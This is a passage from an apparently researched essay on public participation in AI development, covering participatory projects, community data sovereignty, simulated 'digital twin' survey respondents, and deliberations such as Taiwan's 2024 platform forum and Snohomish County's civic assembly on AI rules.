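The study that Yang and Delgado carried out with two co-authors shows how little of this power participants usually get. Its counts for 80 research projects that described themselves as participatory include the following:

| What the project did | Projects |
|---|---|
| Sought to improve the user's experience | 80 |
| Sought to match the system to people's preferences and values | 52 |
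| Had participants help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Left the choice of participants to the project's leaders | 74 |
| Kept community members involved throughout | 3 |

Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 did so only once. People who meet the designers only once can't see what became of their advice or object to the outcome. According to the full paper, no project allowed participants to rule out AI, while the later summary puts the figure at 5%. None of the projects asked participants early on what role they thought they should play.

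The researchers interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many had wanted to do more, and blamed a lack of time, money and support from above. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. It often is, because two hours can be enough to discover that a screen is confusing. But it can be worse than nothing if the organisers then claim public support for decisions that nobody discussed. The same interviewee thought full participation was impossible, because people would have to come to the office and make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. That is a fair objection to involving everyone in everything, but it doesn't rule out letting participants make one or two of the important decisions.

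### Who gains and who pays

Arnstein reproduced a French student poster from 1968 that conjugates the verb "participate" from "I" to "you" and ends with "they profit". AI developers have a good deal to gain from participation. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The researchers worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. One employee said that talking to people helps a company make things they want, and so makes it more profitable. Others thought participation was the right thing to do, but often had to justify it to colleagues by its effect on revenue.

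Participation can also improve a company's reputation, sometimes with very little effort from the company. An employee of a large company mocked the idea that it was being fair because it had talked to some Black people and they had said it was fine.

Participation takes staff time and money, and the developer risks getting an unwelcome answer. The same employee recalled a project whose organisers were told to "go back and get a different answer". Such pressure makes the exercise worse than market research, because a company that pays for market research generally wants to know the truth. These interviews can't establish how common the pressure is. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of the people who accepted were already interested in participation. Companies also have little incentive to reveal what they do, since some regard their methods as commercial secrets.

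Participants may gain knowledge, but organisers usually decide what kind. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 intermediaries, who recruit participants and turn what they say and do into something developers can use. Several had run tutorials. One, whose project asked people to record objects in different places and lighting, said that participants needed to know how AI works to understand the request, because otherwise their data and the resulting system would be "rubbish".

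This tutorial combined education with data collection, and the data requirements determined what it taught. Participants learned what would make them better contributors, which probably did not include reasons to refuse. Meanwhile, the intermediaries learned about the participants' lives and needs. Cooper and Zafiroglu call this an asymmetric division of learning. It also frustrated some participants, who wanted to discuss their own problems, but the conversation narrowed to the categories that a model required. Intermediaries at civil-society organisations had a different aim. One wanted people who felt unsure about technology policy to gain the confidence to ask hard questions and push back, which is much closer to civic education.

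Participants mainly give up their time. Some Model Cities residents attended three to five meetings a week, and most did not know they could claim for babysitting and transport. Without pay, only people who can afford to give up their time will come, which is a reason to pay participants even if pay seems out of place in a democratic exercise. Courts pay jurors for similar reasons.

Raters usually receive only pay. According to Birhane and colleagues, more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the pictures in ImageNet. Researchers often don't mention such workers when they publish a dataset, and the usual protections for research participants often don't cover them. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay them fairly.

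Paying participants fairly for their time doesn't settle who should benefit from the result. Suppose a company pays 1,000 people $30 each to spend an hour ranking answers. It can then use the dataset to train or test every later model. Someone who spent the hour explaining what a grieving user needs to hear gets the same $30 as someone who clicked at random, and neither has any say in how the company uses the data.

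Affected groups are often neither paid nor given a say. An intermediary who discussed diagnostic tools told Cooper and Zafiroglu that the field was "nowhere near" having patients help to develop algorithms, and hoped only for more transparency. One person Yang and Delgado's team interviewed had started with people who were easy to contact, and regretted leaving out those the project was meant to help. Such groups can benefit without taking part, as disabled users may have when Anthropic adopted the public's principle on accessibility. But they can't rely on this, because people may easily approve a rule whose burdens fall on others.

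Academic researchers gain publications and data, but they work under pressure to publish quickly, and a partnership with a community may end when the grant does. Several of Cooper and Zafiroglu's intermediaries found that journals and conferences prefer results that apply everywhere, although participatory projects are often valuable because they fit one place well. These incentives favour large surveys over years of work with a single town.

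### A community that kept its data

One person's rankings are worth too little for her to bargain over, but a community can bargain if it acts together. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, organised a project in which Māori people recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, te reo Māori, in ten days. Birhane and colleagues report that this was enough data to build speech recognition, spell-checkers and grammar assistants.

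The Māori community refused to publish the recordings for anyone to use, although many AI researchers would have done so, and it had to take explicit steps to keep companies from getting them. It established the Māori Data Sovereignty Protocols to keep control of both the data and the technology built from it. The community holds that Māori people must carry out any project that uses the data and be the main beneficiaries. It argued that sharing the recordings would let companies with no connection to the language shape the language's future.

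Masakhane is a network of more than 400 volunteers who work on translation for African languages. Its members collected and checked the data themselves, voted on their meeting agendas and produced tests for translating English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues admire the project, but point out that a company with more computing power could use what the volunteers have shared to build a profitable product while giving the speakers little or nothing.

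Te Hiku comes close to the top of Arnstein's ladder, and its contributors were also teaching machines a language on their own terms. But outside researchers can't freely check or build on data that a community holds back, and a Māori speaker may wait longer for her language to work on the phone she already has. The word "community" can also hide differences in power, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, so it matters which Māori people make the decisions.

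It would be hard for people who supply preference data to do the same. Māori speakers had recordings that a company could not easily get elsewhere, and they had institutions to act for them. OpenAI's respondents were strangers to one another, and the company could have replaced them if they had demanded control of the data. To set terms, raters would need something like a union, or a trust that held their answers and negotiated over each new use.

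### Four questions about any exercise

Four questions can help an outsider tell whether an exercise is tokenism:

- Could participants change the question?
- Could their answer bind the organiser?
- Did the organiser tell them what happened?
- Who keeps the results, and who can use them?

Arnstein's playground surveys show why participants need to be able to change what they are asked, and Te Hiku shows why it matters who keeps the results. Arnstein defines an exercise as tokenism if people have no assurance that their views will count, so the most important question is whether their answer can be binding. The other questions separate a respectable consultation from a bad one.

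The method alone is a poor guide to whether participation is tokenism, because a company can ignore a citizens' jury or promise to follow the results of a survey. Groves and colleagues nevertheless classify surveys as non-participation, lower than Arnstein did, and place citizens' juries and other deliberative methods among the degrees of citizen power.

OpenAI began the announcement of its 2025 survey by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But the survey fails the first two questions, because participants could not change the prompts and nothing they said could bind the company. It does better on the third, since OpenAI gave reasons for its decisions. On the fourth, other people can use the released data, but only OpenAI can use it to change the Model Spec. The survey is therefore consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, though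 its participants got better reporting than the residents Arnstein described usually did.

Meta's forum on AI glasses does about as well on the first two questions and worse on the third. One of the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) was who should decide the rules for this technology, which is unusually open for a company to ask. Americans consistently preferred to leave the decision to individuals, while Indians slightly preferred that governments decide how people use the glasses in public. But participants voted on proposals that the organisers had written, and Meta didn't have to follow either country's answer. Meta says on the page that its product teams "receive briefings" on the findings, but it doesn't name a decision that changed. Elsewhere, it promises periodic updates on how each forum is affecting its decisions, so it may yet give participants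 a better answer. If it takes the Indian result seriously, it could say whether it would support government rules there.

The organisers have a good reply to the charge of tokenism. OpenAI describes its survey as an early experiment, and the quality of a binding result depends on the process that produced it. If the company had bound itself to the answers, it might have had to permit tailored political messages, which could harm millions of people who never took the survey.

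Organisers can also say that participation benefits others besides the company, though Arnstein's ladder does not count such benefits. Broxmeyer says that Meta publishes its forum results so that other companies, researchers and governments can learn from them. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, associate director Alice Siu calls the findings essential for policymakers and technology companies. OpenAI's open dataset may be even more useful, because universities and small developers can use it to study preferences that they could not have afforded to collect.

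These are good reasons to run consultations and publish the results, but they don't make a consultation democratic. An organiser can pay people properly, ask for their views and say in advance that it will make the decision itself. Arnstein would still call that tokenism, which seems too harsh when nobody has been misled. Open data also has drawbacks for participants, since large AI companies are among those best able to exploit it. For a survey of strangers, releasing the data is probably better than leaving it with one company, provided participants know beforehand who may use their answers and for what.

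A bad binding decision would also do much less harm on some questions than on others. OpenAI could promise to adopt the majority's choice on a default that any user can change, such as how much a chatbot qualifies its answers. If the majority chose badly, users could change the setting, and the participants would still have reached Arnstein's seventh rung on one small decision.

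## Could simulated participants replace real ones?

If OpenAI had had a program that could predict exactly how each of its 1,000 survey respondents would rank every answer, it could have skipped the survey. It would have had the same rankings, found the same disagreements with the Model Spec and drafted the same changes, using only some computing time. An accurate simulation could replace the participants in any exercise that only has to produce data.

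A simulation is no use for the other two purposes. People don't learn how a chatbot works or gain a say in its values when a program answers questions in their name. Even if pollsters could forecast every vote perfectly, the predicted winner would have no right to take office until people had voted. Organisers can test their own purpose by asking whether they would swap their participants for a perfect simulation. If they would, they are collecting data, even if they describe the exercise differently.

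Researchers have already begun to replace real participants with simulated ones. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy, and *Habermolt* (2026) is about delegating deliberation to AI representatives.

### Making a model answer for someone else

The cheapest method is to give a language model a person's demographics, such as "a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who votes Republican," and ask how she would answer. The model relies on what it learned in training about such people, so it has little basis for telling apart two women who fit the same description.

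Survey records give a model more information about a person. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, including tests of personality and reasoning. A researcher can put one person's whole record into the prompt and then ask the model a question that isn't in the record. A model set up to imitate a particular person or group is often called a digital twin.

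The third method starts with a long interview. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. A model then read each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered questions as that person. When the transcript didn't contain an answer, the model had to infer it. For example, a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school was unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

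### How close the imitations come

The best-known result from the 2024 study is that the interview-based simulations were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Because people are inconsistent, the researchers had participants take the survey again two weeks later and measured the simulations' accuracy relative to how often participants repeated their own answers. If someone repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the simulation gets 68 of the 100 right, its relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

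In autumn 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper and ran the simulations on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The last column below divides each score by the participants' own consistency:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched, % | Relative accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
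| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| Both, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2 | 95 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Giving everybody the same answer already scores 75% on this scale (first row), which makes the famous 85% look less impressive. Demographics add almost nothing to that baseline, but interviews and survey answers add a lot. The best simulations now come close to people's own consistency on this questionnaire.

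A simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the public. On average, the correlation between real participants' attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the simulations based on demographics and 0.38 in those based on interviews and surveys combined. Simulated people's attitudes are too predictable from their politics. An organiser who used simulated people to calculate group-aware consensus would probably reject some principles that real people on both sides would have accepted.

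Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, so they have an interest in the method's success. But they write that their findings do not establish that simulated observations "can, or should, replace human observations".

### Unfamiliar questions and unusual people

The General Social Survey is a fairly easy test, because its questions are decades old and models have been trained on a great deal of text about how Americans answer them. Questions about how AI should behave are often new. Few pollsters, for example, have asked whether a chatbot may write a political argument tailored to a father of two.

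Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins on harder questions. They invited people from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, and gave the same tasks to their twins. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close each answer was to the person's own, was 74.8%. Twins built only from demographics scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer estimated the human average about as reliably as a sample of ten real people would.

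Some of the errors would matter a great deal to an AI company. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they imitated, and found targeted online content less intrusive. A developer that consulted them about AI could therefore overestimate how friendly the public is to technology. The twins also tended to give correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong. That makes them poor substitutes for people in a deliberation, which is partly meant to show how people's views change once they learn something.

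These twins ran mainly on GPT-4.1, an older model, but switching to newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much. Peng and colleagues found that the twins were more like a generic model than like the people they simulated. Park and colleagues' revised study is more encouraging, because its newer simulations, based on interviews and surveys, were more like their own people than like a generic model. But those simulations answered familiar kinds of questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new kinds of questions.

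Elections allow a cleaner test, because no model can have read the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used a version of GPT-6 to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, five weeks before the vote. The simulations missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. The simulations did worst on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has a motive to publish such results, but anyone can check the forecasts against the returns. The gap in accuracy was fairly small, and simulated voters cost much less than real ones.

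The gap can be much larger on obscure subjects. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the mistakes that all the simulated people share from using the same model.

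Simulations are also less accurate for small groups. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, write that Verasight's first simulations came within four points on common political questions for the whole population, but missed by an average of ten points for subgroups and up to 30 for the smallest. Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups. In the Senate test they understated those differences, so an organiser can't apply a standard correction.

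Better methods may narrow these gaps. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that needs no interviews, can run on a laptop and gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the accuracy gaps between income groups and between education groups were no larger than the gaps in those groups' own consistency. But only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, so the study included few of the people who are hardest for models to imitate.

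### Global Dialogues and the test for twins

Simulated answers have to be compared with real ones to find out whom the simulations get wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped to organise Anthropic's public constitution, collects real answers through its Global Dialogues. It ran six in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes online answering questions about AI and responding to other people's views. AI companies and governments can submit questions, and anyone can use the data.

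Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, argues that people associate democratic input with arduous surveys, expensive focus groups and delays to innovation. She says it must become "fast, easy" and, more importantly, connect to the performance of AI models. Her argument is somewhat persuasive because most consultations have changed little, and a low score on a published test is harder for a developer to ignore than a report on public opinion.

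*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes a test in which a model receives a description of a group, such as American women aged 18 to 25 who live in cities, along with some of the group's past answers. For example, the model might be told that 70% of them find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. It then predicts what percentage would choose each possible answer to a question it hasn't been shown, such as one about emotional bonds with chatbots. CIP compares the prediction with the group's actual answers. Predicting percentages is a better test than naming the majority view, because a model that always named the majority view would make every group look unanimous.

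CIP says it aims to find out which communities the models misrepresent. This is useful even to people who dislike digital twins, since companies and governments will probably use them anyway. If a model badly misrepresents older people in rural India, an organiser has a specific reason to ask them directly.

But a model that passes gives an organiser a reason not to consult people. CIP says its framework "lays the groundwork for scalable deliberation", in which representative models would explore policy questions and identify points of consensus. An official who has to choose between a six-month consultation and a model with a certified score of 95% for her country may well decide that she already has the public's view. One reader replied to Zarinah Agnew's post that it was "deeply irresponsible" to normalise such a use of the technology.

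CIP does not propose to stop consulting people. It will need new answers from them for as long as it tests twins, because opinions change and developers may train later models on the published answers, in which case a high score could reflect memory. But people's role could narrow from telling developers what they want to supplying answers for checking whether a model can predict it.

The Global Dialogues also show that one set of answers can be used for different purposes. When CIP launched the project, it listed four uses for the results, none of which concerned what participants would learn. But when it invited outsiders to build things with the data, the overall winner was a detective game for children who had not taken part. It was designed to teach them why people in different cultures have different hopes and fears about AI. Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues Challenge*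 also lists an entry that simulated users' preferences, which could help a developer avoid asking users directly.

### What accuracy can't supply

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against replacing participants. (Its lead author, William Agnew, is not CIP's research director.) It reviews 13 papers and three commercial products that propose using AI models in place of people. The intended benefits were faster research (14 of the 16), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting people from harm (six). Anthropic's original method for training on a constitution is one of the 16, because it uses a model in place of human raters.

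Agnew and colleagues separate practical problems from intrinsic ones. The practical problems include false statements, weak imitation of minorities and trained models' failure to keep up with changing opinions. They accept that technical progress may solve these, and it has already partly solved some.

The intrinsic problems would remain even if the simulation were perfect. Agnew and colleagues follow Arnstein in holding that participation should give people a share of power. A person can withhold her data, complain, quit or go to a journalist if the project seems unethical, but her simulation does none of this for her, and the developer can switch it off. Agnew and colleagues also find it ironic that some proposals would simulate marginalised groups to make up for having excluded them.

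This objection is strongest where participants had power to begin with. Replacing the Philadelphia residents who held a veto would have taken an important power away from them. OpenAI's respondents had no veto, so replacing them would have taken much less from them. People may sometimes be better off if a model takes their place, for example when the job is to provoke a chatbot into producing abuse.

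Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers understand participants by imagining themselves in their position. If an alien pressed the button for "2" on a preference scale, nobody could be sure that it preferred anything. This requirement seems too strict if the only goal is prediction, because a forecast can be useful even if nobody shares the forecaster's experience. It matters more when a developer wants to know *why* people object to a rule. A twin will supply a reason, but the person it imitates may never have had that thought.

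The Pew Research Center thinks AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that a core principle of polling is to ask real people about their views.

### Helping a human process

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that simulations can still complement human participants, but cannot replace them. An organiser could try out a questionnaire on simulated people before giving it to real ones, and fix the questions that the simulated people interpret in different ways. It would be riskier to drop a question because all the simulated people agreed, since Pew found that simulations make some opinions look nearly universal when they aren't.

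Simulations could also fill in votes that real participants didn't cast. In Anthropic's experiment, Polis replaced the many missing votes with averages. A model that had read a participant's other votes might guess better. The organiser could then show her the guesses that affected the result and let her correct them, so she would keep control of her own opinion and see many more of the issues.

A simulated opponent might even help with civic education. The rater who preferred the balanced answer about basic income never heard from anyone who disagreed with her, and a model could present the opposing view at any time. But if it exaggerated the differences between groups, she would learn to argue against a caricature, whereas a real opponent could tell her that she had misunderstood him.

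Agnew and colleagues suggest conditions under which substitution might be acceptable. Participants would help set the agenda, keep checking whether their substitutes represented them, and have a way to object. Organisers would also have to ask people whether they wanted to hand over their role. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. But someone can believe that without wanting an AI to take over, and might change their mind after seeing what their twin had said.

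## Can one process both teach people and guide AI developers?

People sometimes change their answer to a question after learning more about it. A teacher would call that a success, but a developer who is collecting judgments must decide which of the two answers to use.

Teaching people and guiding developers help each other in some ways. Raters who know a subject are better at spotting false answers about it, so teaching them improves the data. Elster thought people needed a purpose beyond their own education to benefit from taking part, and guiding a developer can give them one.

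Teaching participants and guiding developers compete mainly for time and for control of the agenda. An hour spent briefing participants can't also be used to collect their rankings. A developer who wants comparable answers must ask everyone the same questions, but people often learn by pursuing whatever puzzles them. The quickest way to get clean data is to recruit people who need little teaching, as Anthropic's researchers did when they screened out Americans unfamiliar with generative AI.

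### First reactions and considered views

Opinions can change a lot in a weekend. At Meta's forum, opposition to always-on AI glasses rose by 18 points among Americans. The argument for using the later opinion is that it takes more of the facts into account. For example, a woman might approve of a chatbot that remembers past conversations because she is tired of repeating herself. Then someone in a discussion points out that her teenage son uses the same account and could ask the chatbot what she has been worrying about, and she decides she wants memory off by default. The risk existed when she gave her first answer, and she would probably have changed her mind anyway if her son had learned something private this way.

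Considered views matter even more when a rule affects people outside the conversation, as a rule on the tailored political arguments in OpenAI's survey would. Quick polls also work poorly for detailed proposals. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling on AI regulation gives only broad indicators of how the public may judge different options.

The argument for collecting first reactions is that most users never attend a briefing. Suppose a chatbot adds the warning "This answer may contain hallucinations." A participant who learned the term at a briefing that morning will understand the warning, so the developer can't learn from her that it confuses other people. The people who write briefings also have some influence on participants' views, and someone who has studied AI for three weekends is no longer a typical user.

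Whether first reactions or considered views are more useful depends on what the developer wants to know. First reactions are a good guide to how an answer comes across, such as whether it seems clear, patronising or too long. Considered views are a better guide to rules whose consequences a user can't see from one conversation. A developer can also record both, as a Deliberative Poll does, and compare them. If most people like a feature at first but reject it after an hour's discussion, many users will probably come to resent it once they find out how it works.

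But discussion doesn't always produce a single considered view. For the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had 28 Montréal residents rate and rank pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained. Across the thesis's studies, people agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones, such as whether a street is inclusive. Mushkani thinks cities should record the remaining disagreement instead of treating it as noise in the labels.

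### What 2,000 hours can buy

Suppose an organiser can afford 2,000 hours of participants' time. That is enough for 4,000 people to take a half-hour survey, or for 100 people to spend 20 hours each in an assembly. If both groups are random samples, they compare as follows:

| | 4,000 people for half an hour | 100 people for 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error when opinion is evenly split | About 1.5 points | About 10 points |
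| Expected members of a group that makes up 2% of the population | 80 | 2 |
| What it can reveal | How common a first reaction is, and how large groups differ | How views change, which reasons people find convincing, and what rule they would write |
| What it can't reveal | Whether people would keep their view after hearing the objections | How common a view is in a small group |

A developer could learn from the survey that 52% of people want a chatbot to mention its political bias, but not what those people would say to the other 48%. The assembly could produce a wording that both sides accept, although two members of a small religious minority can't represent everyone in it.

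Organisers can still detect a large change of opinion in an assembly of 100 because they survey the same people twice. If 25 members start supporting a proposal and 10 stop, support rises by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. A five-point change could easily be due to chance.

An assembly also costs more to run than a survey that takes the same number of hours, because it needs rooms, speakers and facilitators, while a survey needs little more than a website. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an automated moderator can produce the same effects as face-to-face Deliberative Polls. If it can, each additional group would be much cheaper for the organiser to run, though participants would still have to give up their weekend.

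The organiser could also divide the hours. A survey of 1,600 people would use 800 hours and show where the public disagrees. Forty people could then spend 20 hours each discussing those disagreements, using another 800. The last 400 hours would go to a survey of 800 new people, who would read the group's proposal and the reasons for it. If they rejected it, the developer would know that the reasons had convinced the group but not people outside it.

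A project in Mushkani's thesis combined depth and scale in a similar order. Over two years, 30 community organisations in Montréal helped to define what makes a public space inclusive. They came up with 634 concepts, which became six criteria, and the project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The participants therefore influenced what the project measured. Mushkani used the comparisons to tune an image-generating model and asked residents to judge the results. The residents preferred the tuned model's image in 700 cases and the original model's in 300, so the training evidently helped, but they had no preference in the other 1,100, more than half the total.

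### Taiwan asks 447 people about online platforms

Taiwan held a deliberation that aimed both to inform participants and to guide policy. Tang, who was digital minister at the time, describes it in a transcript on SayIt. In early 2024, deepfakes were appearing in fraudulent online advertisements, and the government didn't want to respond with top-down censorship. It used 111, a number that people recognise as the government's, to text 200,000 random phone numbers and ask what the country should do. Thousands volunteered to take part.

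On 23 March 2024, 447 people met for an afternoon on Stanford's automated online platform. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists false information, deepfakes and forged media among the problems they discussed, in addition to scams. One of the four topics was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or the government's oversight of them.

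Tang describes the participants as statistically the same as the wider population. However, 12 of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in digital fields and the other 32 of ordinary citizens, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. Including the specialists may have improved the technical discussion, but it makes the combined figures a less exact guide to what the public would think.

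Participants answered a survey before and after the discussion, and 436 completed both. A page of Japanese notes, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, reports some of the ministry's results. After deliberating, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 85.5% wanted substantial fines for platforms that harmed it by misusing AI. Agreement had been even higher before the discussion, by 3.2 and 4.4 points respectively.

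A half-hour survey would therefore have given the government nearly the same answer on these two proposals. The afternoon added some assurance that support would hold up once people heard the arguments against the proposals. The government needed that assurance because platforms were likely to make those arguments in public. But the figures only record opinions, so they can't show how much people learned about AI or regulation.

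In July 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Few other public deliberations about AI have preceded a binding law so closely. Under the act, large advertising platforms must verify who places an advertisement and disclose who paid for it, or face fines. A platform that fails to remove a fraudulent advertisement after a warning can also become liable for victims' losses. In 2025 the government fined Meta under the act for incomplete disclosure.

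Tang has credited the assembly with the law, and it probably helped, since a minister can point to 85% support when a platform objects. But the assembly is unlikely to have been the law's only source. In 2023, Taiwan had already placed similar duties on platforms that carried investment advertisements, and fraud victims were demanding action. The act's subject, scams, is also much narrower than information integrity, which the assembly had discussed.

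### A county writes rules for its own AI

Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 residents and includes some of Seattle's suburbs, gave its participants far more time. Its council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a civic assembly, a type of mini-public common in parts of Europe. Journalists then reported that officials in the nearby cities of Everett and Bellingham were using chatbots for speeches, contracts and replies to residents. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), a Bellingham employee had prompted an AI tool to steer a software contract away from one company.

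The organiser, the National Civic League's Civic Genius programme, posted 15,000 invitations. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services to reach people without a permanent address, then chose 40 residents by lot to match the county's population. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to make the final decisions. Each received $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is below Washington State's minimum wage but would help with childcare or transport.

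Over three weekends in May and June 2026, members heard from specialists in technology, law and government, worked in small groups, and edited their proposals on screens at their tables. They then voted anonymously. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that a recommendation needed 80% support and that 35 of more than 50 passed. Six of the 29 voters could therefore block a proposal.

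The members wanted the county to tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system, and to audit riskier systems more often. If an algorithm's decision harms a resident, they wanted an employee to check it by hand and offer a way to appeal. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution after considering factors such as accuracy and accountability. It was presumably easy to accept because it leaves open which uses qualify. Members had more difficulty deciding whether AI may replace county employees.

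These rules apply to an organisation that uses AI and don't change how anyone trains a model. They could still influence developers indirectly. A county that has promised to audit its systems has a reason to buy only from companies that allow audits, and if enough counties did the same, companies would be under pressure to allow them.

The evidence that members learned is mostly their own testimony. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and left with a better understanding of how other people use AI. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, had expected to help the county make the most of AI, and began to think about its social effects. A speaker, Al Hleileh, was impressed that members asked what happens to their data when a supplier is sold. Hleileh runs Civic Marketplace, a procurement company that sponsored the article quoting him, but the question is still a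 good one. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says that FIDE North America, an organisation that works on such assemblies, would evaluate the process. Testing what members knew before the first weekend and after the last would be a valuable part of that evaluation.

Jared Mead, a councillor who promoted the assembly, said its members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. He also admitted that most elected officials, including himself, had little idea how government staff were using AI. An assembly can therefore also educate the officials who read its advice.

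The aims of teaching members and advising the council conflicted over the environment. Jessica Rhodes wanted more time on AI's environmental impact and felt that the organisers kept dismissing the subject. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, replied that the group had to concentrate on the question the council had asked. Both had a point, because members were trying to understand a technology that uses a great deal of electricity, and the council wanted advice about county services. If the organisers had given the environment a whole day, members might have learned more about what mattered to them but produced fewer recommendations that the county could use.

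The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations, and The Herald expected it to say which ones it would adopt and why. Members presented their report on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The following week, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognized their work. Mead hoped to pass as many recommendations as possible, though probably not all, and said he would be disappointed if the council just filed them away. Recognizing the work did not mean adopting the recommendations, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, which announces a public discussion of the assembly on 2 November, lists what members approved but mentions no resulting law.

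### Software for questioning a law

Most people will never be invited to an assembly, so some researchers are building tools that anyone could use alone. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reading, questioning and redrafting the rules that govern AI. The system holds 3,653 versions of laws, bills and policy documents from cities, states and national governments. A resident can find a bill about chatbots, ask what consent it requires, and open the passage that supports each part of the answer. She can also ask for an explanation from another viewpoint, such as a policymaker's or a philosopher's, then edit the bill and publish her version for comment.

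The researchers tested the search on 360 questions that required finding the right documents first. On average, it retrieved 83.0% of the relevant passages, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. On another test where the documents were already fixed, it retrieved 99.1%. Finding the right law seems to be harder than finding the right sentence in it. Gaikwad and colleagues caution that these figures measure how much evidence the system finds, not whether its answers are correct.

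The researchers also watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 use the system in sessions of about 55 minutes. Participants worked with a New York law on automated hiring in public bodies and a proposed North Carolina law on chatbots that handle health information. They read each text alone for three minutes, then explored it with the AI for nine. The researchers then hid the AI and asked them to explain the law and suggest changes.

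Few participants objected to the laws on ideological grounds. They mostly wanted to know how the rules would work in practice. One noticed that the chatbot bill would require licences without explaining how a company gets one. Another saw no enforcement provisions in the hiring law. A lawmaker could act on such comments, and people could hardly have made them without understanding some of the text.

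The study also shows how a teaching tool can influence the guidance it collects. The chatbot bill requires companies to keep data for 60 days, and one participant asked what happens to the data after that and proposed clarifying it. The question was good, but the participant had reached it by following one that the software suggested. If thousands of people sent lawmakers the same comment, it would be hard to tell how many had thought of it themselves.

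Participants also tended to trust the citations without checking them. One praised them as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources" but then admitted to not having checked any. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the cited passage next to each claim so that readers see it without clicking.

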